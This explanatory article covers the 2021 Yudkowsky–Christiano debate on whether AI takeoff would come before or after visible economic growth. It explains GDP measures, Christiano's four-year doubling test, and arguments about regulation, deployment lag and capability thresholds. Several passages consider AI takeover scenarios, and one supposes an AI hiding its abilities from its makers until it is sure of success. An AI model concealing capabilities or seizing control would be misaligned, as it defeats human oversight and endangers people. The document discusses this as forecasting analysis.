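# Predictions that a fast AI takeoff will bring little measured economic growth beforehand

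## What does it mean to say that AI could take off without an economic boom first?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Some people who expect a takeoff soon think world output will keep growing at about its usual pace until an AI system is powerful enough to run the world or wreck it. They think regulation, slow adoption and sectors such as housing and health care will keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. It would also be natural to expect a boom first, with output growing faster and faster as machines learn to do more of people's work, and the increase appearing in growth statistics well before such a powerful system exists.

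Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in online chats in September 2021 that AI could take off without an economic boom first. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-run consequences of AI, disagreed, arguing that profitable, widely used AI would speed up growth first. The dispute reflects two general views of how powerful technology arrives. On the discontinuity view, the decisive AI system comes without earlier systems that had nearly as much impact, while on the continuity view, slightly weaker systems come first and already have a large impact.

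### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods to avoid double counting, so they count bread but not the flour used to make it. Real growth is GDP growth after adjusting for inflation, so 3% real growth means the country produced 3% more goods and services. Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the sum of all countries' GDPs.

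Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. Economists calculate TFP growth as the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Suppose that output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%, and that owners of capital receive a third of all income and workers two thirds. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth (a third of 3%) and labour for about 0.7 points (two thirds of 1%), which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. Labour productivity rises by about 2%. When firms spend heavily on AI, having more computers per worker can raise labour productivity even if TFP does not change.

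The usual source for world growth figures is the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. In October the IMF raised the 2026 forecast to 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), which gives 3.5% for 2025. All of these rates are close to trend growth, the average of recent decades, which is roughly 3% a year for the world.

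Differences of a few tenths of a point in these figures mean little. In April the IMF (2026) forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 with countries weighted by purchasing power, its usual method, and 2.6% at market exchange rates, which give poorer and faster-growing countries less weight. Events unrelated to AI also change the figure. An IMF official quoted in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) estimated that growth would have fallen to 2.5% this year if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand during the war in the Middle East. An AI effect of half a point would therefore be hard to detect in world growth, but the effects in dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano are many times larger.

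### The four-year doubling test

Writers on takeoff had usually called it fast or slow according to how long it would last, but they had been vague about what would show that one had happened. Christiano proposed a criterion that anyone with GDP data could check. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

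Doubling times can be converted into growth rates. If output grows at a steady annual rate *g* and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| World output doubles in | Steady growth per year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | about today's rate |
| 15 years | 4.7% | the fastest doubling so far, which ended in 1975 |
| 8 years | 9% | above India's forecast 7% for 2026 |
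| 4 years | 19% | the interval that must come first in Christiano's test |
| 2 years | 41% | |
| 1 year | 100% | the interval that must come second |

The 15-year record comes from *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post in which Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output took, using estimates compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years. Later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and doubling has taken more than 20 years since. Christiano wrote that this history strongly influences his view of the future. Over those two thousand years growth usually sped up, although steady growth of 3% a year seems normal to anyone born after 1975. His "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with an even faster one. It requires the whole world to grow about four times as fast as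 it did in its best 15 years, and more than twice as fast as India, the fastest-growing major economy, does now.

World output fails the test if it doubles within a single year and no four-year doubling had finished before that year began. The four-year doubling has to finish first because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which output also doubles. If that period counted, nearly every takeoff would pass.

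In one hypothetical history, growth runs at 3% for decades and then at 5%, 10%, 30% and 40% in successive years, and output doubles in the fifth year. Output grows by a factor of 2.1 in the four years before that doubling, so the takeoff is slow by the main criterion (though not by the companion one, since output rises by only about 74% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling starts). In another history, growth in the four years before the one-year doubling is 3%, 4%, 6% and 12%. Output rises by only 27% over those years, so the takeoff is fast, even though people would have lived through a year of 12% growth, which the world as a whole has never come near. A world could therefore fail the test after a large boom that was too short. Yudkowsky's prediction is stronger than a prediction that the test will fail, because he expects no visible boom at all.

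The test also can't classify some futures. If growth climbs to 10% a year and stays there, output never doubles in a single year, so the test doesn't apply. Human extinction is another problem, because no one would be left to measure output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay that summarises the debate, gets around this by supposing that someone could put a dollar value on whatever the AI systems then build for their own purposes. Under that assumption, an AI that destroyed humanity and then covered the planet in factories would produce a one-year doubling.

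AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on AI forecasts, searched estimates of world output reaching back well beyond 10,000 BC for any doubling in *n* years that came without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two such cases. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the time farming began, most likely without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Output doubled again in the 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but this case doesn't count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. The ancient figures are sparse guesses, so the two exceptions are weak evidence. In the better-documented centuries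 since, including the Industrial Revolution, growth has always sped up gradually.

### Three speeds under one name

Christiano's test measures how fast the economy changes. "Fast takeoff" can also refer to how fast AI capabilities rise or how long people have to react, and much confusion in this debate comes from switching between these meanings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the topic widely known, classified takeoffs by how long they last. As AI Impacts summarises him, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano uses the labels differently. If world output doubles over four years and then doubles again within one, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

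AI capabilities and the economy need not grow at the same pace. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. AI can improve steadily for years while its part stays too small to affect total growth, until it is close to transforming everything. GDP growth then rises quickly even though the technology improved slowly. People who predict little growth before takeoff usually expect capabilities to climb steeply, perhaps in plain view, while measured growth stays near 3% because the new capabilities do not reach most of the economy in time. This prediction does not require AI to improve in sudden jumps.

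The terms are confusing because a "fast" takeoff, in the economic sense, is the one in which GDP does nothing unusual for years beforehand. Christiano has pointed out that his slow takeoff implies a larger effect of AI on the world, and sooner. Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff generally also expect the largest effects to come later, counting from today. Both descriptions can be right, because Christiano counts back from the arrival of very powerful AI and Yudkowsky counts forward from the present.

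Time to react is the most important measure of takeoff speed for anyone who hopes to influence the outcome. It runs from when enough people see what is coming to the point of no return, after which nobody can change how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to Christiano's use of growth rates as a proxy for takeoff speed, and reaction time is one possible reason to object. If an AI system, or a company that controls one, gains a decisive advantage while its products are still a tiny share of world output, the point of no return comes before the boom. GDP could then go through a complete four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow even though people had lost the chance to influence it before growth picked up.

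*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes why the speed of takeoff matters in practice. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening, researchers can test AI systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act, though many competing actors shape the result and none controls it. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI may arrive while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away, and any method for keeping it safe has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have more reason to work on policy and institutions, while those who expect a fast one have more reason to finish the technical work early.

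### How the debate ran

The argument is older than today's language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the future of AI. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer. He also thought the first human-like AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks less likely than it did. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human-like to vastly superhuman in between a few hours and a few years. Hanson didn't expect growth to stay at 3% forever, though. In his simple model from 2001, growth rises from 4.3% a year before machine intelligence is widely used to about 40% afterwards, which would double output about every two years.

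Christiano took over the gradualist side with "Takeoff speeds", an essay he posted on his blog on 24 February 2018, which contains the four-year test. In a shorter companion piece, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He was never certain of the gradualist view, and at the time of the chats he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

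On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky read "Takeoff speeds" and typed his objections into a chat channel as he went. Christiano then joined him, and the discussion continued on later days that month. Others also took part, including Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines. The logs came out that November and December on MIRI's website and the forum LessWrong.

Christiano expects world economic growth to accelerate to rates never seen before, including a doubling in four years, before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He was willing to argue on Christiano's terms, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling.

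## What did Yudkowsky predict in 2021, and on what grounds?

Yudkowsky made his prediction almost in passing, in the chat logged in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" described a fast takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that he expected no year of 3,000% growth. His "mainline view", the course of events he thought most likely, was that growth would stay at 5% a year until everyone died within seconds and an AI started remaking the world for its own ends.

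Yudkowsky gave the 5% from memory as the current growth rate. Late that night, he and Christiano discussed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before AI took over, and Christiano corrected the figure to 3 or 4%. Christiano added that world output had grown by about 4% a year in the late 1990s, by 5.5% in 2006 and 2007, and by 3 to 4% a year since 2010. The correction doesn't change Yudkowsky's prediction that growth would stay where it was, but it does make the proposed bet a better test. Yudkowsky had worried that 10% was a little low to be a sure sign of anything, and the correction makes 10% about three times the actual rate rather than twice.

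Yudkowsky was much surer of some parts of his prediction than of others. He considered it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before the end, meaning that he saw more reasons for it than he needed. A week later, he said he did not think he knew a lot about the years before the end in general. His economic reasons differ considerably in strength, and some explain only a delay.

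### Laws and slow institutions

Yudkowsky's most frequent argument was that laws limit output more than a lack of better tools does. Governments that badly wanted to double GDP could open their borders to migrants and let people build houses, without any new technology. They forbid both, so he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. He said that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, though he gave no figures. He often used vaccines as an example. Researchers can already design one in a day, and he thought the rest of the time went to waiting for permission. If the whole process takes eleven months, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens it by about 0.3%.

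Even a tool that works perfectly may remove only one obstacle among several. An AI that translates flawlessly would make it easier to trade or hire abroad, but visas, licences and tariffs would remain. Yudkowsky said he would not be shocked if AI translation spread widely, but he would be much more impressed if it led to noticeably more people working abroad and added to world GDP.

Yudkowsky made the argument most clearly when he, Christiano and Cotra returned to the subject on 20 and 21 September. A driverless car that copes with 99% of road situations, he argued, is almost worthless on ordinary roads. A country could still build new cities for such cars, fenced off from other traffic, and gain a lot from technology that already exists, but no country was doing so. He imagined a neighbouring world with open borders and no legal limits on the supply of housing or medical care, and found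 it very plausible that its output would double before AI hit it hard, though maybe not within four years. He therefore thought early AI would be strong enough to cause a boom, but that the real world would refuse to use it.

Christiano shared some of this pessimism about institutions, but he doubted that every country would forbid the same things. He said companies are free to make many goods more cheaply, including solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and the factories themselves. Housing and health care, he said, are slow sectors that would contribute little to the start of a boom in anyone's view. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries make almost exactly the same mistakes, and that none of them has open borders. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the two argued the point sector by sector, and Shulman found large parts of the American economy with few legal barriers.

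Companies and governments also take a long time to change how they work, even when the law allows it. Yudkowsky expected the economy to find little use for AI as its abilities rose from those of a chimpanzee to those of a village idiot and then an odd immigrant. He expected companies that did adopt AI to use it badly, perhaps by replacing outsourced customer service with even worse chatbots.

Christiano answered that deployment lag, the time between a technology working and being widely used, shrinks as AI improves. He argued that weak AI takes a long time to deploy and very powerful AI will take almost none, so some AI in between should take an intermediate time. Shulman added that better AI can help manage its own deployment. Yudkowsky thought the lag came mostly from regulators and organisations, and that smarter software does not make regulators work faster. He expected the lag to stay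 long until an AI no longer needed anyone's consent, and then to vanish.

He concluded from this that small improvements go to waste in the economy, and only those large enough to get around its institutions succeed. His example was e-gold, an early online currency backed by gold. A version that worked 10% better would earn its inventor nothing, because e-gold is illegal. Bitcoin, which has no company for regulators to close, grew to a value of a trillion dollars and attracted huge amounts of electricity and computing hardware.

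By this argument, weaker AI systems run into the same institutions and earn little. Yudkowsky thought that a system clever enough to transform the world quickly despite bureaucratic resistance would already be clever enough to improve itself to overwhelming power, unless its makers had managed to control it. An economic boom and a takeover would then need about the same level of ability, which leaves no years between them for output to double. Bitcoin is an awkward example for that last step, because it got around regulators without being able to overthrow them, and its value built up in public over twelve years.

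### Why world GDP stays on its track

Yudkowsky also based his prediction on how world GDP behaves. He wrote that some processes stay smooth despite sudden changes, and that world GDP is among those that tend to return to their earlier path after a shock. A week later he explained that this is because world GDP adds up more small things than almost any other figure, and because production has many stages, so a leap at one stage soon runs into a limit at the next.

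Arithmetic alone makes an economic boom hard to produce. Suppose that in one year AI doubles the output of an industry that makes up 1% of the world economy. World growth rises from 3% to 4% that year, then falls back. Growth of 10% would require seven industries of that size to double in the same year. Doubling world output in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which would take sixteen such industries doubling in the first year alone.

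Limits at other stages of production reduce the effect further. Yudkowsky said that Amazon could not ship ten times as many goods even if its warehouse costs fell to a tenth. Shulman replied that Amazon had raised its sales faster than it cut its logistics costs and still had plenty of market share to win. His reply applies less well to the whole economy, because sales that Amazon takes from other shops add little to total output.

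The tendency to return to trend is easier to see after bad shocks than after good ones, because people work hard to replace what they have lost but don't try to undo gains. The IMF still expects world growth of about 3% this year despite the war in the Middle East, partly because countries and companies adjusted to it. A sudden improvement stops adding to growth only when it meets bottlenecks between stages of production, and how soon that happens depends on how many stages improve together.

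The argument that ups and downs cancel out in a large sum has a similar gap, because it assumes they are unrelated. A technology that most industries adopt in the same decade pushes them all in the same direction, and Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries at once. The trend has also changed before, since the time world output took to double shrank greatly over the centuries up to 1975. The tendency to return to trend is therefore a good reason to expect ordinary growth next year, but a weak reason to expect it for the next thirty years.

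The one exception Yudkowsky allowed was an AI that builds its own molecular machinery, because it would not be held back by stages of production that others control.

### Prototypes ahead of the market

The decisive system may also exist before weaker systems built on the same technology go on sale. Yudkowsky expected a research project to build it as a prototype, and he expected prototypes to be much more advanced than any product available at the time. In his example, a company with a world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would not approve the car until a few years later, after the world had ended.

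The owners of an advanced AI might also keep quiet about it. If it could design microscopic factories, but not well enough to save or conquer the world, showing what it could do would bring them unwelcome attention, so they would wait. An AI that understood its own position might hide its abilities from its makers until it was sure of success. Either way, the most capable systems would add almost nothing to GDP when they mattered most.

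Christiano did not believe in the weird, powerful prototype. He asked for precedents of a technology that went straight from doing nothing to doing something enormous. Yudkowsky named the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile, each of which received only a small part of the money then going into transport or weapons. Christiano also said that new AI tools usually start as weak demonstrations and then improve. His example was Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. He thought it was not yet useful, and guessed that its yearly value would climb quickly to under $10 million and then double every year.

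Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness to prevent anyone from coming out of nowhere with an AI that earns a great deal, but thought someone might still come out of nowhere with one that ends the world. Yudkowsky agreed and added a technical reason. He expected the decisive system to be the first to cross some threshold, as a nuclear pile does when each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one other. If AI has such a threshold, earlier systems need not have had anything close to a proportionate impact, even without regulation.

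### What the view allowed and what would have surprised him

Yudkowsky told Shulman that, even with flat GDP, his view allowed for people doing strange and powerful things with AI a couple of years before the end, but did not require it. If he had to bet on where income would jump, he would choose a lightly regulated field, such as coding tools or anime-style romantic chatbots. Asked what people might see by 2031 if nobody had built AGI, he listed self-driving cars, a much stronger Codex, and a companion-chatbot industry worth $100 billion. In comments under the log that November, he guessed that companion chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before AI could drive freely on public roads.

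He also found it easy to imagine companies buying AI chips in massive numbers while the economy stayed sluggish. He thought much of the chip use might stay on the fringes of the economy, in areas like entertainment and companionship, which can make money without making anything else cheaper to produce. Income can also understate the value of AI. He pointed out that when several companies sell similar coding tools, they may earn much less than the tools are worth to their customers.

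If the world lasted until 2035, Yudkowsky could see deep learning becoming as widespread as computers were in 1995 or 2005. By 2005 most office workers in rich countries used a computer, but world growth in the years around those dates was only 4 to 5.5% a year, by the figures Christiano gave in the same chat. Yudkowsky thought AI that widespread would not fulfil Christiano's prediction, which required trillions of dollars to go into the specific technology that leads to the decisive system.

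Yudkowsky thought a year of 10% growth in world output was possible but fit Christiano's view better than his own. He wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, when output could grow by 10% on paper only because it had not grown the year before. Otherwise he found such a year hard to picture. He suggested it might happen if someone used a strong language model to fake a wave of enthusiasm on Twitter for letting people build more housing. If AI spread so widely that it clearly caused 10% growth, he would agree that this resembled the beginning of Christiano's story, partly because AI would have taken so long to become decisive.

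Yudkowsky made a separate allowance for growth from building computers. If producing computing capacity makes up 2.5% of world output and quadruples, it adds about 7.5% to the total, which he rounded to 10%. He would see this growth as part of an AI's rapid self-improvement, since computing capacity contributes directly to better AI.

He came closest to ruling out the sums of money that Christiano expected. Christiano thought that spending on AI research and development would grow from about $10 billion a year in 2021 to trillions, largely in the hope of future profit, and that AI revenues would probably reach the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because investment on that scale needs the prospect of huge profits, and he expected bureaucracy to block most ways of making them. The one exception he could picture, which he did not think likely, was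 that chatbots would persuade hundreds of millions of vulnerable people to give away much of their income and many governments would fail to stop it.

He softened part of this little more than an hour later. Shortly after midnight he wrote that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research and development, and the decisive system could still be an odd prototype off to one side. The following week he tentatively suggested that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would start to look a little like Christiano's world. Spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, so someone who began undecided between the two would end up about 95% sure of Christiano's. He did not rule out either amount, and he did not take back his earlier claims about revenue.

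Factories separated Yudkowsky's view from Christiano's more clearly than money did. Yudkowsky would not be very surprised if Tesla fully automated a plant that turns refined metals and computer chips into cars, and he expected such a plant to have very little effect on GDP. If Tesla were preparing to make a factory fully self-copying, with its own mines, chips and solar panels, that would show that Christiano was right. Christiano expected to see such factories before the end, but only after the four-year doubling had begun.

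### Which of the reasons depend on timing

Yudkowsky put no date on these predictions. Cotra thought he put the probability of doom by 2030 above two thirds, but Rob Bensinger of MIRI later added a note to the log saying that she had misunderstood. The date matters because some of his reasons could keep growth flat indefinitely, while others would only delay a boom.

Slow adoption delays the economic growth from AI. Suppose companies need ten years to put a new kind of AI to full use. If the decisive system arrives three years after that AI, growth stays close to trend until then. If it arrives after twenty years, companies have had ten years of full use, and the gains should show up in the growth figures. The lead of prototypes over products also only delays growth, because it ends when the products catch up or the owners start selling.

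Part of the legal argument is also about delay. Yudkowsky expected self-driving cars by 2031 because ten years is long enough for many countries to approve them. Restrictions on housing and migration have already lasted for decades, and governments may keep them however capable AI becomes. These restrictions could slow growth on any timeline, but only in the activities they cover. The barrier that Bitcoin got around could also last as long as the institutions behind it, though each extra year gives people another chance to find a way past it.

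"Massively overdetermined" is a fair description of Yudkowsky's prediction only if the decisive system comes soon. Almost any one of his reasons is enough to explain ordinary growth for another five years. Ordinary growth through thirty years of steadily improving AI would be much harder to explain, because laws and institutions would have to keep AI out of most of the world economy for that whole time, or AI would have to remain too weak to be worth much to anyone.

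Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected a decisive AI system to arrive without a trillion-dollar forerunner, "especially for nearer timelines". He suspected that Shulman expected more growth because Shulman thought AI would take longer. Shulman denied this. He thought that broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in less than a year. He still expected AI to produce a great deal of economic value first, through systems that reason less well than people but have learned from far more experience than any person could.

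## Why would the search for profit make weaker AI transform the economy first?

Christiano expects a boom before takeoff mainly because people like to make money. If an extremely capable AI system would be worth a fortune, a slightly weaker one would be worth nearly as much, and somebody would have built and sold it earlier. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made this case, which has four steps:

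1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make.
2. The slightly worse system will be nearly as useful. It would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. Investors and companies will see this and pay for the worse system as soon as someone can build it.
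4. Large profits and much faster growth will therefore come before the extremely capable system.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse system, which should itself come after a slightly worse one, and so on back to modest tools. Christiano therefore expects AI's value to climb over years.

Christiano also gave a version about fundraising, which Yudkowsky quoted in their logged chat. If someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half of $X for an AI that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. If $X is $10 billion, the earlier investor spends $5 billion and recovers it in six months by earning about $830 million a month. That is roughly a hundredth of 1% of world output, a tiny share for an AI that transforms the world. Christiano applied the same reasoning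 to war. If an AI could give its owner unbeatable military power, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on an AI that gave a merely large advantage, and used it to seize the project.

Six months of profit falls far short of a four-year doubling, though. Taken literally, the fundraising step has to work eight times in a row to cover four years, and because the sum halves each time, the earliest developer would raise only about $40 million. Small losses of usefulness also compound over eight steps. If each system is 90% as useful as the next, the system from four years earlier is 43% as useful as the last. If each is half as useful, the earliest is 0.4% as useful. A long boom therefore depends heavily on how close "nearly as useful" is to equally useful.

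Yudkowsky accepted that a more primitive version should earn a lot of money if the technology, the thinking ability it produces, and what that ability can achieve in the world all improve smoothly, but he didn't think they do. He also objected that the earlier investor would have to be able to control such a powerful system, and that sensible owners would hold it back until they could use it to keep the world from ending.

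### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano also expects AI in any field to become steadily more useful until it produces as much as people do, which he called the crossover point. The field's total output is what people and AI produce together, and AI's part grows faster. If people in a field produce 100 units a year and AI's output doubles every year, AI produces 50 units in the year before the crossover.

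| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

AI doubles every year, both before and after it matches people in year 4. The total grows faster each year even though AI's rate of improvement stays the same.

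AI research itself is the most important field for this argument. Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not earlier, when doubling took a year. He expected that human culture had similarly overtaken biological evolution when it became about as fast, well before it became enormously faster. After AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

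If doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, with each taking half as long as the last, they all fit within two years. If the crossover argument is right, it rules out a takeoff that goes from human-level research to overwhelming power in days. But it does not leave enough time for world output to double over four years, so most of the boom would have to come from AI that is still worse than people at improving AI.

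Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could identify the crossover. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what one would plot on a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results or revenue improve for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the computing power measure would be nice to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. Earlier in the chat he had asked what happens if AI speeds up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole system, including bottlenecks, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept it from ever doubling. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day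 became willing.

Christiano answered the idea that self-improvement would make AI progress explode by arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback does not work so smoothly, and gave the example of a nuclear pile. The chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing if each sets off 1.001.

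The arithmetic of such a pile also partly supports Christiano's view. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. When *k* is below 1, one improvement eventually produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. If *k* rose from 0.5 to 1 over several years, researchers would notice their work speeding up well before the threshold, but if it rose that far in a month, they would have almost no warning. The existence of a threshold therefore doesn't determine how long the run-up lasts. Yudkowsky thought that the time between mediocre and great self-improvement might be a month, or even an hour.

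### Is a slightly worse system nearly as useful?

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the inference that similar AI systems would have similar impacts. He argued that an AI built on 19 of the 20 crucial ideas behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability, and that an AI with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the impact. He thought much of Christiano's essay relied on the intuition that an earlier AI with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact.

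Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is chimpanzees, which he estimates have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but less than 10% of the impact. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

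Christiano called this the best argument for a fast takeoff but still a weak one. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for inventing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, even though simple changes might have made them far better at all three. Knowledge also benefits groups much more than the individuals on whom selection acts. AI companies, however, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find simple, valuable changes early. The blog essay compares chimpanzees to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but few companies make that mistake. Christiano thought that an AI at the chimpanzee's stage, if developed to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018.

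Yudkowsky agreed that people who aim for general ability should see a somewhat different curve of progress from evolution's, and he found it plausible that general ability will first appear in an AI much simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he thought human evolution showed that a small change in design can open up many kinds of work at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's forecast also requires an AI with a very particular level of ability. It must be general enough to double the world economy in four years, but neither it nor any rival can lead to something decisive in that time.

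*Continuing the takeoffs debate* responds to Christiano's reply with rough probabilities of 50% that simple changes would have made animals much better at building on one another's knowledge, and 30% that people will keep making every simple, powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's reply doesn't strictly need people to find every such change, since progress could stay fairly steady if companies missed some of them for a year or two. Longer oversights would be more serious, and researchers have made them before. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limits.

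The same post describes how usefulness could jump even if evolution had been aiming for it. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copies lasts about ten rounds on average. At 95%, it lasts about twenty. This small gain in accuracy doubles the time a group keeps a skill and can build on it, so culture may become valuable quite abruptly. The post also notes that modern AI differs from most technology because a training process works out the details instead of an engineer. Researchers understand little of what the process builds and may fail to specify exactly which abilities they want, so they could make some of the same mistakes as evolution.

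The post mentions in a footnote that AI has one advantage over chimpanzees, which is that people can fill the gaps in its abilities. A program that writes good first drafts but cannot check facts is valuable to someone who can check them, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs to survive. An incomplete AI can therefore earn money long before it could run a business alone, so the chimpanzee is a poor guide to profits. It is a better guide to how quickly an AI might gain the ability to act without people.

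Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his argument, which he thinks otherwise has a great record. Yudkowsky said that an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but it wasn't almost as important. Christiano said he would be pretty persuaded if the arguments for a fast takeoff were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a sudden change. Physicists could explain why a bomb would be different. Yudkowsky's threshold is the same kind of explanation, but nobody had measured such a threshold in AI.

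The Wright brothers' Flyer is a weaker case for Yudkowsky. He pointed out that their earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower. In a table of inventions posted under a *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a commenter listed aviation as a plausible discontinuity and rated it "Big". But in the chat logged by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano argued that people had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as they improved it. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had worked on it. The Flyer shows that a machine can suddenly gain an ability, but the economic effects came later and more gradually, as Christiano would expect.

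Yudkowsky also asked where the company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, and the cryptocurrency that had 10% as many transactions as Bitcoin a year before Bitcoin. These cases reflect how customers divide a market more than how much a technology can do. Shoppers prefer the biggest store and traders the most widely used currency, so a slightly worse rival can end up with almost nothing. An AI company with the best model might likewise take most of the sales, but a slightly worse model could still have earned a great deal a year earlier, when it was the best available.

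Christiano eventually said that he had no strong view about forerunners that contain 90% of the technology. His claim was that whatever the world-ending system does, an earlier system could do practically the same thing. If one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. This version of the argument avoids most of Yudkowsky's examples, but it assumes much of what the two men disagree about, because with a sharp threshold, no earlier system would have nearly the same ability.

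*Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites evidence from AI Impacts that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, which makes the version about abilities a reasonable default. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the length of the run-up in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. Its best guess was that training an AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, closing that gap would take four years, or less if growth were faster. The estimate covers what AI could do and doesn't account for how much of that work companies would let it do.

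A slightly worse system will therefore probably exist and be valuable, but it is much less certain to be nearly as valuable as the better one. Nearly equal value is plausible for systems a few months apart, but the difference could be large over the several years that a four-year doubling requires.

### Could investors overlook the right path?

Christiano's argument also depends on investors funding the technology that leads to the decisive system, and doing so early. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that played the board game Go far better than earlier programs. He said it contained little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go ability.

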